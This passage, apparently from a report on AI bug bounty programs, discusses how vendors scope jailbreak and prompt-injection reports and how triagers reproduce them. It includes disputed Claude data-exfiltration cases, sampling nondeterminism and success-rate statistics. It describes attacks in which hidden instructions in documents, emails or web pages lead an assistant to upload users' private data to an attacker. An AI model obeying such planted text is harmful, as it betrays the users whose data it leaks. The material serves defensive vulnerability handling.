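A company's claim that it already knew about a flaw internally is harder for a researcher to check. Willison (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious website got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic paid nothing because it said it had already found the flaw internally. It has since stopped Claude's web-reading tool from following links inside the pages it fetches. The company may well have been right, but a researcher in this position has only its word. A vendor could, with little effort, make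 the decision easier to accept by giving the date of the internal record.

This question will come up more often. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google reports 15 times as many duplicate reports across its bounty program as in 2023, which it links to researchers' use of AI. Google will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, no sooner than 30 days after the flaw is fixed. Researchers will then be able to look up some known flaws, but not those Google hasn't fixed.

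### The argument over jailbreaks

When Google reviewed its first year of AI reports, it gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of scope. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays only the first reporter, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are duplicates. Any model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fully mitigating them "may be completely infeasible". Kotsovinos and Flynn later added that content problems need long-term safety training across the whole model. In their view, the feedback button suits this better because it records details such as the model version and the user's context.

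The case for excluding everyday jailbreaks from bounty programs is convincing. When triagers have already received many reports of ways to make a chatbot swear, another one gives engineers nothing new, and paying for each would attract many more.

OpenAI's condition that a report must lead to a clear fix is a better reason for excluding jailbreaks than the claim that their number is infinite. Indirect prompt injections may be just as numerous, and vendors still pay for reports of those that steal data. They can do this because they can limit what a successful injection achieves, as Anthropic did by restricting which links Claude could follow. With a jailbreak, the forbidden text is itself the harm, so the vendor often has no permission it can remove.

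The point about the user's own session is also weaker when a chatbot helps someone plan an attack, because the victims are outside the conversation and may never have used the product. Vendors partly allow for this by asking whether the information was already available. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information a search engine would easily find, and Google's older rules had a similar exclusion. Microsoft's category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content covers only information not readily available to the public.

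Researchers have pushed for wider scope, and Google acknowledges that they consistently ask it to do more about jailbreaks. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), from the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, argues for this because models can now find bugs and write complex exploits, and a jailbreak gives the attacker those abilities.

Researchers can still report flaws that a bounty program excludes, since Google has a feedback button, Microsoft a portal and Anthropic an email address for safety problems. Some critics therefore overstate the problem when they say that exclusion leaves serious flaws with no channel at all. But a feedback button offers no reward, and a researcher who has found a way past every refusal on a dangerous subject presumably joins the same queue as users reporting ordinary factual errors. A program could keep its exclusion and still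 fix this by having a triager forward such a report to the safety team and tell the researcher where the report went.

Vendors have also begun to pay for jailbreaks in a few dangerous areas. Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes a second round in May 2025, which lasted about a week and offered up to $25,000. In July 2026 Anthropic opened a bounty on HackerOne for jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Its severity criteria include how easily others could discover the technique, how easily someone could turn it into a tool and how many abilities it unlocks. These criteria partly address Google's complaint that the impact of a jailbreak is hard to assess, but they don't settle which jailbreaks are duplicates.

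OpenAI has made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the GPT-5.5 round, the agreement covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. This keeps dangerous material private, but it also seems to stop participants from warning another vendor whose model has the same weakness.

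0DIN can set a wider scope because a jailbreak is useful to it even if nobody fixes it. According to CyberSecTools, 0DIN turns validated findings into tests for customers' AI systems. It places simple refusal bypasses in its lowest reward tier and the most serious chains of jailbreaks in its highest.

### A disputed report about Claude

On 25 October 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger reported through HackerOne that an attacker could steal data from people using Claude. He explains in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude collect private material, such as an earlier conversation, and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude's code-running feature had recently gained network access, and its default settings allowed connections to Anthropic's API.

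The report was closed an hour later as "explicitly out of scope as outlined in the Policy Page", with the explanation that it was a model safety issue. Rehberger doesn't identify who made the decision, so it could have been a HackerOne triager or someone at Anthropic. After he published his findings, Anthropic told him that the flaw was in scope, according to SecurityWeek. In an update on 30 October, he wrote that Anthropic had said the report should not have been closed and had blamed a problem in its process.

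Most of the scope questions had easy answers. Anthropic made the product and chose its default network settings, and the victim was another user who lost private data. It was harder to decide whether the flaw was a safety issue or a security issue. The attack began when the model obeyed text it should have ignored, which looks like a safety problem, but it ended with data leaving through a connection that ordinary software allowed. Rehberger proposed that Anthropic restrict the feature to the logged-in user's account. Engineers could do this without retraining the model, which is a good reason to treat the flaw as a security issue.

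Rehberger's own argument was broader: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." This supports his case, but it would also make every deliberate jailbreak a security flaw, which few vendors accept. The stolen data and the available fix support his case better than the presence of an adversary does.

Anthropic's documentation had already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending information to outsiders, and advised users to watch it and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Such a warning doesn't prove that the behaviour is known or intended, though a hurried triager could read it that way. The default setting was called "Package managers only", and Rehberger pointed out that users might wrongly assume this made it secure. Users could read the general warning without learning that this setting failed to prevent the risk.

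Five months earlier, Anthropic had accepted a similar report from Rehberger. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how he hijacked Anthropic's programming tool and leaked data through a different network route. He reported the flaw on 26 May 2025. Anthropic quickly rated it 7.1 out of 10, or "High", on a standard severity scale, and reported a fix on 6 June. The products differed, so the two decisions aren't fully comparable, but the earlier one shows that Anthropic was able to treat data theft by a hijacked model as a security flaw.

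OpenAI's practice of passing reports between its safety and security teams would help in a case like this, because a triager who thinks a report belongs to another team can transfer it instead of closing it. A program could also require a second opinion before anyone closes a report that claims the theft of another user's data, which would have taken Anthropic a few minutes in October.

The reversal settled only whether the report was in scope. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, January 2026) describes an attack by the security firm Prompt Armor on another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork. The product allowed outgoing connections only to approved domains. These included Anthropic's API, which the attack used to upload a user's files to an attacker's account.

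## Reproducing behaviour that changes from run to run

Once a report looks complete and in scope, the triager tries the attack. If it doesn't work, the researcher may have made a mistake, but there are many other possible causes, some in how the model selects words and others in the product around it. Most of these other causes aren't visible on the screen.

### How a model picks each token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into the probabilities for the random draw. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the standard formula, known as softmax with temperature:

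$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $p_i$ is the probability of picking that token. The denominator adds up the numerators for every token in the vocabulary, so the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose an assistant has just read an email with hidden instructions, and only three tokens can come next. "Here" begins a summary for the user, "send" begins a request to the email tool, and "Should" begins a question to the user. Their scores are 2, 1 and 0.

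| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here" (summarises the email) | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| "send" (obeys the hidden instructions) | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| "Should" (asks the user) | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 1, the three quantities are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing 2.72 by 11.11 gives "send" a probability of 24.5%, so the attack works in about one run in four. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Here" approaches 100% and the attack stops working. A triager who chose temperature zero to get a stable result would then reject a flaw that affects a quarter of runs in the product. If "send" had the highest score, testing at temperature zero would make an occasional leak look certain. The triager should therefore use the product's settings wherever possible.

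Many products also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. A setting called top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Another, top-p, keeps tokens in order from the most likely down, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 removes "Should" and raises "send" to 26.9%. A top-p of 0.6 leaves only "Here", so the attack never works.

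Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so sampling one different token can change the rest of the reply. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this matters more in agents, where a few different tokens can mean a different tool call, whose result feeds into the next step. An attack might need the assistant to open an email, obey it and then call the right tool. If each step has an 80% chance of working once the previous one has, the whole attack succeeds in about half of runs.

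The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. With the same seed, model, input, software and arithmetic, a run repeats exactly. Chat products don't usually let people set a seed, and some vendors that offer one through an API promise only to try to make results repeatable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested OpenAI's API with fixed seeds across thousands of completions and found rare differences, concentrated at a small number of token positions.

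### Why temperature zero still varies

On most commercial services, the same input can give different outputs even at temperature zero. At that setting, the software normally picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, so the output should not vary.

Rounding partly explains why a model's output can change from run to run. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A model computes its scores for possible next tokens through an enormous number of additions, and when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in one score can change which token the model picks.

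Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change between two identical requests. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that the common explanation is wrong for language models in normal use. According to that explanation, the order changes because a graphics processor (GPU) runs many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same numbers every time.

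The company instead traces the variation to batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the low-level GPU routines, called kernels, split up their sums differently depending on the batch size. When a person sends the same prompt twice, the server may therefore do the arithmetic differently because more people are using the service the second time. The process isn't random, but the user can't see or control the other requests that affect it.

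To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The answers included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, though it comes from one model and one prompt.

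A triager cares less about how many different texts an attack produces than about how many different effects it has, since two runs can differ in wording and leak the same email. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) comes closer to the triager's problem because it counts the different sequences of actions that agents took. Over five runs on each of 20 questions at temperature zero, GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.0, meaning that they took the same actions every time they were given the same question. Raising the temperature to 0.7 made the sequences more varied but changed no model's accuracy by more than two percentage points, so agents often reached the same result through different actions.

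Models vary widely in how often they repeat an answer word for word. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. A triager therefore can't assume that one model will be as consistent as another, even when both come from the same vendor.

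The length of the output also matters. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then repeated them on a busy server. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but almost nothing matched after the first difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changes in batch size and in the number or version of GPUs have the largest effects on reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. All else being equal, an attack that takes effect in the first few words should be easier to repeat than one that depends on the end of a long chain.

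Vendors could remove this source of variation, but their models would run more slowly. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of its kernels. Gond and colleagues found that making one of 11 simultaneous requests repeatable in this way cut the server's total output by 56%. They say that people mostly use repeatable output for debugging and verification. A vendor's triagers might therefore be able to use a private copy of the model in this mode. Outside triagers could do the same only with models whose weights are public, for instance by running them in the open-source software SGLang. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers built on the Thinking Machines kernels.

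At ordinary temperatures, random sampling causes far more variation than rounding does. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct at temperature zero, while almost every run gave a new answer at 0.7. A triager testing a chat product should expect variation from both sources and can rarely separate them.

Even a temperature setting of zero may not take effect. Anthropic returns an error if a developer changes the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many vendors' models, ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7. Agno, a framework for building agents, used to drop an explicit zero for Claude without warning and use the default of nearly 1. A triager who trusted the setting on OpenRouter or the older Agno would record a random test as a repeatable one.

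### What can change outside the model

Hydari and Iqbal distinguish variation in the model's output from changes in its input. If the input has changed, the triager isn't repeating the researcher's test, and no temperature or seed setting can correct that.

The vendor may have updated the product without notice since the researcher's test, and even an announced change can prevent a triager from repeating it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, and all requests to it through Anthropic's API now return an error. Researchers can apply for continued access, but a triager at an outside platform who hasn't done so can't repeat the test on that model.

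Some products choose between models for each message, for example by sending easy questions to a cheaper one, so the researcher and the triager can use the same app and reach different models. The same open-weight model can also behave differently between hosting companies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* links these differences to how the companies format the input and compress the model, among other causes. A report about an open-weight model should therefore name the host.

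Vendors often test a new feature on a small share of accounts before releasing it to everyone, so the triager's account may lack a tool that the attack needs. The researcher may not know that the feature was being tested, so the vendor needs to compare the settings of the researcher's and triager's accounts.

Safety filters can also pass an output in one run and block it in the next, especially if the wording differs slightly. A triager who sees only a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or from a filter, but can usually find out from the vendor's logs. The source matters because a tool call may already have happened by the time a filter blocks the output.

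Memory and earlier messages can also interfere with the triager's own runs. If a triager retries a refused attack in the same chat, the model's input includes the first attempt and its refusal. Each run should therefore start in a new conversation.

Web pages, search results and the data behind tools can also differ between the two tests. In the subject-line leak example, a triager's new test mailbox may contain only the attacker's email. The assistant could obey every instruction in it and still have nothing to leak. The triager needs to fill the mailbox with invented messages before the test can show whether the attack works.

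### Protecting real users during tests

Researchers testing an attack that steals data must not use a real victim. ITPro reports that OpenAI's safety bounty requires any victim account to be a test account the researcher owns, and forbids testing that risks damaging or compromising anyone's real account. Microsoft asks Copilot researchers to create a personal account for testing and, where possible, to include "MSOBB" in its name to mark it as security research. Microsoft's rules of engagement also require researchers to avoid harming customers' data, their privacy or the availability of the service.

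For the email attack, a researcher can meet these rules by sending the hostile email from one of their own test accounts to another, with invented messages supplying the stolen subject lines. If the attack works through a web page, the researcher should put the page where other people's assistants are unlikely to read it, since hidden instructions on a popular public site could hijack those assistants during the test.

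The published rules are addressed to researchers, but triagers need the same precautions. A working proof of concept may send data to the researcher's server, so a triager who runs it in an ordinary work account could leak the company's own email. The triager should use invented data and change the destination to a server the triage team controls. Changing the destination also alters the prompt slightly, so if the attack then fails, the triager should retry it with the original address from an isolated account.

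Test accounts protect people but make the test less realistic. They are usually new, with no memory and few files, whereas an ordinary user may have years of email and several connected services. If an attack depends on stored data or connected services, failing to reproduce it on an empty account is weaker evidence against the report.

### A replay procedure

The causes above suggest this order of work when an attack doesn't appear at the first attempt:

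1. Preserve the original logs and files.
2. Replay the researcher's input exactly, with the same settings.
3. Repeat the attack from a clean test account.
4. Change one factor at a time.
5. Compare the product with the API.
6. Try the current version, if the earlier steps used an older one.

The first step is to save the logs, because the vendor may delete them on a schedule. For agents, Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the whole input the model received, its output, each tool call and result, any retries, the safety filters' decisions and changes to the agent's state. The final answer often doesn't show where two runs diverged. For example, a log might show that the assistant tried to send the email but the mail server timed out.

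A triager outside the vendor has to build this record from API calls. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), a study of repeated answers from six AI services, gives a good example. It records the date and a three-minute window for the calls, the model requested, the model name each service returned, the server's address and any extra settings. It lists the services' default sampling settings as unknown instead of guessing them. But a returned name is useful evidence only if it refers to one version, and one service returned the same name that was requested, "mistral-large-latest", which doesn't identify a fixed version.

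An exact replay should use the saved web page or email and, where possible, the recorded results of tool calls. Hydari and Iqbal call this freezing or replaying the environment. The triager can use it to check whether the model still responds the same way to the same input, then run a second replay with live tools to see whether the attack works in the current product. If only the frozen version works, something in the live environment has probably changed.

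Some vendors' systems restrict exact replay. Anthropic's API returns records of a model's reasoning, which developers can send back with the next message. The API drops records from Claude Fable 5.1 if they are sent to an older model. For API accounts created since 31 August 2026, Fable 5.1 also returns an error if someone replays its reasoning after changing the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message. A triager who opens a new account and changes one of these could get an error that wouldn't occur with an older account. The error doesn't show whether the attack works, so the triager shouldn't count it as a failed run.

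Running the attack from a clean account shows whether it depends on something in the researcher's account. If the attack fails there, the triager can add the researcher's custom instructions, then the memory, then the connected services, with several runs after each change. Adding everything at once might bring the attack back but wouldn't show which part was responsible. Fixed seeds and temperature zero can help by removing most of the random variation, as long as the triager doesn't treat the resulting success rate as that of the real product.

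A direct API call usually lacks the product's system prompt, memory, tools and some of its filters, so comparing its results with the product's can show whether the weakness lies mainly in the model or in the software around it. The comparison works best when the triager knows which model the product used and can copy its settings. If an outside triager has to guess the model or settings, the results may differ only because the guess was wrong.

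Many triagers presumably start with the current version because it is the only one they can access. This is reasonable, because if the attack works there, the flaw exists and they can skip most of the diagnosis. Otherwise, they still need the other steps.

Payment can also depend on the model version. Microsoft's Copilot bounty requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version. OpenAI has set a date after which its biology bounty covers only GPT-5.6. An update can make an accurate report ineligible, and a triager should record that reason instead of suggesting that the researcher was wrong.

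Programs have published parts of this procedure. Microsoft asks researchers to test on the latest version and to provide conversation IDs and steps that start from a fresh install. Bugcrowd's triagers repeat the researcher's steps. The advice on logs, frozen environments and seeds comes from Hydari and Iqbal, who wrote it for anyone running agents, not specifically for bounty programs. Changing one factor at a time and comparing the product with the API are ordinary ways to find faults that follow from the causes of variation. Microsoft's Copilot rules and OpenAI's safety bounty announcement don't mention either method, though the companies' triagers may well use them.

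### What a failed replay suggests

The pattern of successes and failures can point to a cause.

| What the triager sees | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works in some runs on every account | Random sampling | Count more runs at the product's own settings |
| It works on the researcher's account but not a clean one | Memory, custom instructions, a staged feature or a different plan | Add these to the clean account one at a time |
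| It works with the saved page but not the live one | Somebody has changed the page | Keep testing with the saved copy |
| It works through the API but not in the product | The product's system prompt or filters block it | Check which surface the researcher reported |
| It works in the product but not through the API | The attack needs the product's tools, memory or retrieved content | Test those parts separately |
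| It works on an old version but not the current one | An update has removed or weakened the flaw | Find out what the update changed |
| It always fails, but the original logs show the effect | A low success rate or a missing condition | Investigate the logged event |
| It always fails, and the logs show no effect | A mistake, an invented report or incomplete logs | Ask for the conversation ID and original files |

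These clues can mislead when they come from only a few runs. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about one time in six. A triager who sees it work on the researcher's account and then fail five times on a clean one might blame memory for a difference that is due to chance.

"Not reproduced" means that a particular person's attempt at the attack failed under particular conditions. It takes much more evidence to conclude that the vulnerability is not real, because that is a claim about what the product can do. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that asking a model repeatedly can expose unsafe behaviour after an initial refusal. An attacker can also keep trying, or send one hostile email to thousands of people and succeed if it works on only a few of their assistants.

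If the vendor's logs show that an assistant sent private data to a stranger, the leak happened even if nobody can reproduce it. The triager should then send the case and the logs to engineers, who may be able to remove the permission that allowed the leak without finding out why the model followed the instruction that time.

However, a program can't keep every unrepeatable report open. A researcher can always blame a failed reproduction on the model's randomness, even if the report was invented. Closing a report is fair when the logs contain no evidence of the behaviour and a reasonable number of runs have failed to reproduce it. Bugcrowd's "Not Reproducible" is a better label than a general "not applicable" because it describes the outcome of the test. The closing message should give the version, dates, account type and number of runs, so that a researcher who knows of a missing condition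 can point to it and ask for another attempt.

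## How many runs are enough, and what success rate counts

Suppose the attack that leaks subject lines works in six of a triager's ten runs. That 60% is only an estimate of the attack's true success rate, which is the share of runs that would succeed if the triager could repeat the attack a huge number of times from the same starting state. Another ten runs could easily produce four successes or eight.

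### Estimating a success rate

If every run has the same chance of success and no run affects another, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution. For an attack with true success rate $p$, the probability of exactly $k$ successes in $n$ runs is

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The first factor is the number of orders in which the successes and failures could occur, which is 210 for six successes in ten runs. An attack with a true success rate of 50% gives exactly this result 20.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% gives it 3.7% of the time. Six out of ten therefore fits a 50% rate much better but doesn't rule out 30%.

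A confidence interval turns this reasoning into a range of plausible true rates. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works reasonably well for small numbers of runs:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With six successes in ten runs, the numerator is 0.792 ± 0.359 and the denominator is 1.384, so the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. If triagers calculated such intervals for many reports, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for their report.

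The simpler formula taught in many introductory courses is unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. After ten successes in ten runs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for uncertainty, while the Wilson interval gives 72% to 100%.

Halving the width of the interval for a success rate takes roughly four times as many runs. Twelve successes in 20 runs give an interval of 39% to 78%, and 60 in 100 give 50% to 69%.

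The number of runs needed depends on what the triager is deciding. One success confirmed in the logs is enough to show that the leak can happen. Rejecting a report, or comparing its success rate with a reproduction threshold, takes more runs.

### When every run fails

An attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of failing five times in a row, so a triager who always stops after five failures will miss most attacks of this kind.

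Even when every run fails, the results put an upper limit on the success rate. The usual limit is the success rate $p$ at which $n$ failures in a row would have a 5% chance, found by solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, the answer is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table compares this shortcut with the exact limit.

| Runs, all failed | Chance of missing a 10% attack | Upper limit from 3/n | Exact upper limit |
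|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 3% | 3% |

Thirty failures in 30 runs are good evidence that an attack works less than about 10% of the time under the test conditions. They do little to rule out an attack that works 2% of the time, which would fail 30 times in a row more than half the time.

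The same arithmetic applies to a vendor's claim of zero successes. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 2.3%. But bounty hunters search for attacks that work, so a low average across a vendor's own scenarios is a poor reason to disbelieve a bounty report.

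### What OpenAI's 50% rule leaves open

In its safety bounty, OpenAI applies the 50% rule only to attacks in which an attacker's text can "reliably hijack" a victim's agent. For harmful agent actions not listed elsewhere, it requires plausible and material harm but states no success rate.

OpenAI's announcement still contained the rule in July 2026, and neither Pogorelec nor Clubic mentions a change to it in November. But the program runs on Bugcrowd, where OpenAI could change the detailed terms without revising its announcement. A researcher with a borderline attack should check those terms first.

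ITPro reports a second requirement, that issues be "consistently reproducible". Few people would call a 50% success rate consistent. Perhaps OpenAI does for agent hijacking, but a triager could also demand more. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* points out that rewards are at OpenAI's discretion, so passing the test doesn't guarantee payment either.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number of runs. One success in two runs and 50 in 100 are both success rates of 50%, but the 95% Wilson interval is 9% to 91% for the first and 40% to 60% for the second.

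It also doesn't define the starting state, whereas OpenAI told participants in its GPT-5.5 biology bounty that their jailbreak must work "from a clean chat". The starting state could matter more for agent hijacking, because the agent may have memory, connected accounts and a half-finished task when it processes the attacker's text.

It is also unclear whose runs count. Suppose the researcher gets eight successes in ten runs and the triager gets two in ten. The report passes on the researcher's count and fails on the triager's, and the combined rate is exactly 50%. Combining the counts would be a mistake, because if both people were testing an attack with the same success rate, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. The triager should look for a difference between the two accounts instead.

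The two people also need to agree on which runs to include. Suppose the mail server times out in four of ten runs, so the assistant never opens the attacker's email, and the attack works in four of the other six. The success rate is 40% of all runs, or 67% of the runs in which the assistant read the email. Leaving out runs with technical faults is reasonable if the triager sets that rule beforehand. Runs in which the assistant itself leaves the email unopened should count as failed attacks, since a real attacker would face the same obstacle.

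### How often a fair test gives the wrong answer

The natural way to apply the rule is to try the attack ten times and accept it if at least five runs succeed. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% fails this test about 38% of the time, while one with a true rate of 30% passes about 15% of the time. The table shows the results for longer tests with the same 50% cut-off.

| True success rate | Passes with 5 of 10 | Passes with 10 of 20 | Passes with 25 of 50 |
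|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 37% | 24% | 10% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 56% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 94% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% | 99.9% |

Running more tests separates attacks that succeed 30% of the time from those that succeed 70% of the time very well. It doesn't help with an attack whose true success rate equals the threshold, because the chance that such an attack passes falls towards one half as the number of runs grows. Any fixed cut-off has this problem, so a program should decide whether it would rather accept some attacks that are below the threshold or reject some that meet it.

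To avoid rejecting valid reports, a program could advertise a required success rate of 50% but accept any attack that succeeds in at least 20 of 50 runs. An attack with a true rate of 50% would then pass 94% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% would pass about 8% of the time. Fifty runs are a lot to do by hand but may be manageable with a script.

Another option is to start with ten runs and continue only if the result is unclear. With ten runs, the whole Wilson interval lies below 50% only after zero or one success, and above it only after nine or ten, so two to eight successes call for more runs. A triager could settle the extreme cases quickly and use the saved time on the rest. Repeated checks raise the chance of error slightly, and the program should fix the rule in advance.

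### The case for a threshold

OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for choosing 50%, but a threshold can save triagers time. A triager who wants a 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once needs five runs if its success rate is 50%, and 59 runs if it is 5%. If each run takes three minutes to set up, five runs take 15 minutes and 59 take nearly three hours, which is too long for a team with a long queue to spend on every report that might be true.

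The same numbers apply when engineers test a fix. If an attack that used to work 50% of the time fails five times in a row, the fix has probably had some effect. If the attack used to work only 5% of the time, the engineers would need about 59 failures in a row to be similarly confident.

A reliable proof of concept also helps engineers develop the fix. In describing its security bounty, OpenAI says such a proof isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it, according to Pogorelec. The program pays a bonus for these proofs, which Clubic puts at 15%. A bonus encourages researchers to improve a weak attack but, unlike a minimum success rate, doesn't exclude those who can't.

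### What retries do to a low success rate

The main objection to a threshold is that attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

OpenAI's rule would exclude an attack that succeeds 5% of the time, because the rule requires a rate ten times higher. But an attacker who tries it 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

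Retries are realistic when they are easy for the attacker and failures don't alert anyone. An attacker can send the same email to 10,000 people whose assistants read incoming mail. At a 5% success rate, about 500 of those assistants would obey it, and the 9,500 failures might go unnoticed. A poisoned web page has a new chance to work each time another user's agent reads it. If an agent checks the same inbox every morning, one email could have several chances to work against the same victim.

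Attacks on a single chosen person are harder to repeat. Fifty emails would look suspicious, and the assistant may end the attack on the first attempt by warning its user about hidden instructions. The attacker may also need the victim to click something each time, or the vendor's abuse controls may shut down the attacker's account. If the attacker gets only three tries, an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once.

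Vendors and government testers now report what happens over repeated attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation concluded from experiments on agent hijacking that testing several attempts may give more realistic results. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when testers repeated the attacks, according to a summary of that work by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers.

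Some figures come from system cards, the reports vendors publish on how they tested a model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat covers attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 (system card published February 2026) while the model operated a graphical interface. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results for two later Claude models. The last column of the table below applies the retry formula to each single-attempt rate.

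| Model | Source | One attempt | Several attempts | If all tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Schneier | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

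The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models. But in every row, repeated attempts succeeded much more often than a single attempt, though less often than the formula predicts. The gap is widest where attackers had 100 or 200 attempts.

A likely reason is that the single-attempt figure averages over easy and hard cases. Imagine 100 attacks, of which ten work half the time and 90 never work. The average success rate is 5%. After 50 tries of each, the ten working attacks will almost certainly have succeeded at least once, so the total is 10%, far below the 92% from the formula. A vendor's average therefore can't show how likely one reported attack is to succeed over repeated tries, so the triager has to measure that attack.

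These averages also suggest that a 50% threshold is hard for a researcher to meet. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, though it adds that this isn't the probability of a breach in a live product. An average attack would fall far short of the threshold, so the researcher has to find an unusually good one or improve a weak one by rewriting it.

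An attacker could do the same rewriting, so an attack that works 20% of the time now may later work 80% of the time. A program that rejects the report because of its low success rate loses the chance to fix the weakness before someone else improves the attack.

A minimum success rate is easier to defend as a rule for deciding which reports to pay for and which to review first than as a measure of danger. An attack that steals private data from anyone whose assistant reads a malicious message is serious even at a 5% success rate, and a program that pays nothing for such a report should at least send it to engineers. If the worst result is an odd sentence in a summary, a 50% threshold does users very little harm.

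### Runs that share an account, a day or a model version

The formulas so far assume that runs are independent of each other, but runs in the same account often aren't. Suppose a vendor has switched on a new tool for half of its accounts, and an attack always works with the tool and never without it. The success rate across all accounts is 50%, but a triager with one account will see either ten successes in ten runs or none, and either result will look conclusive.

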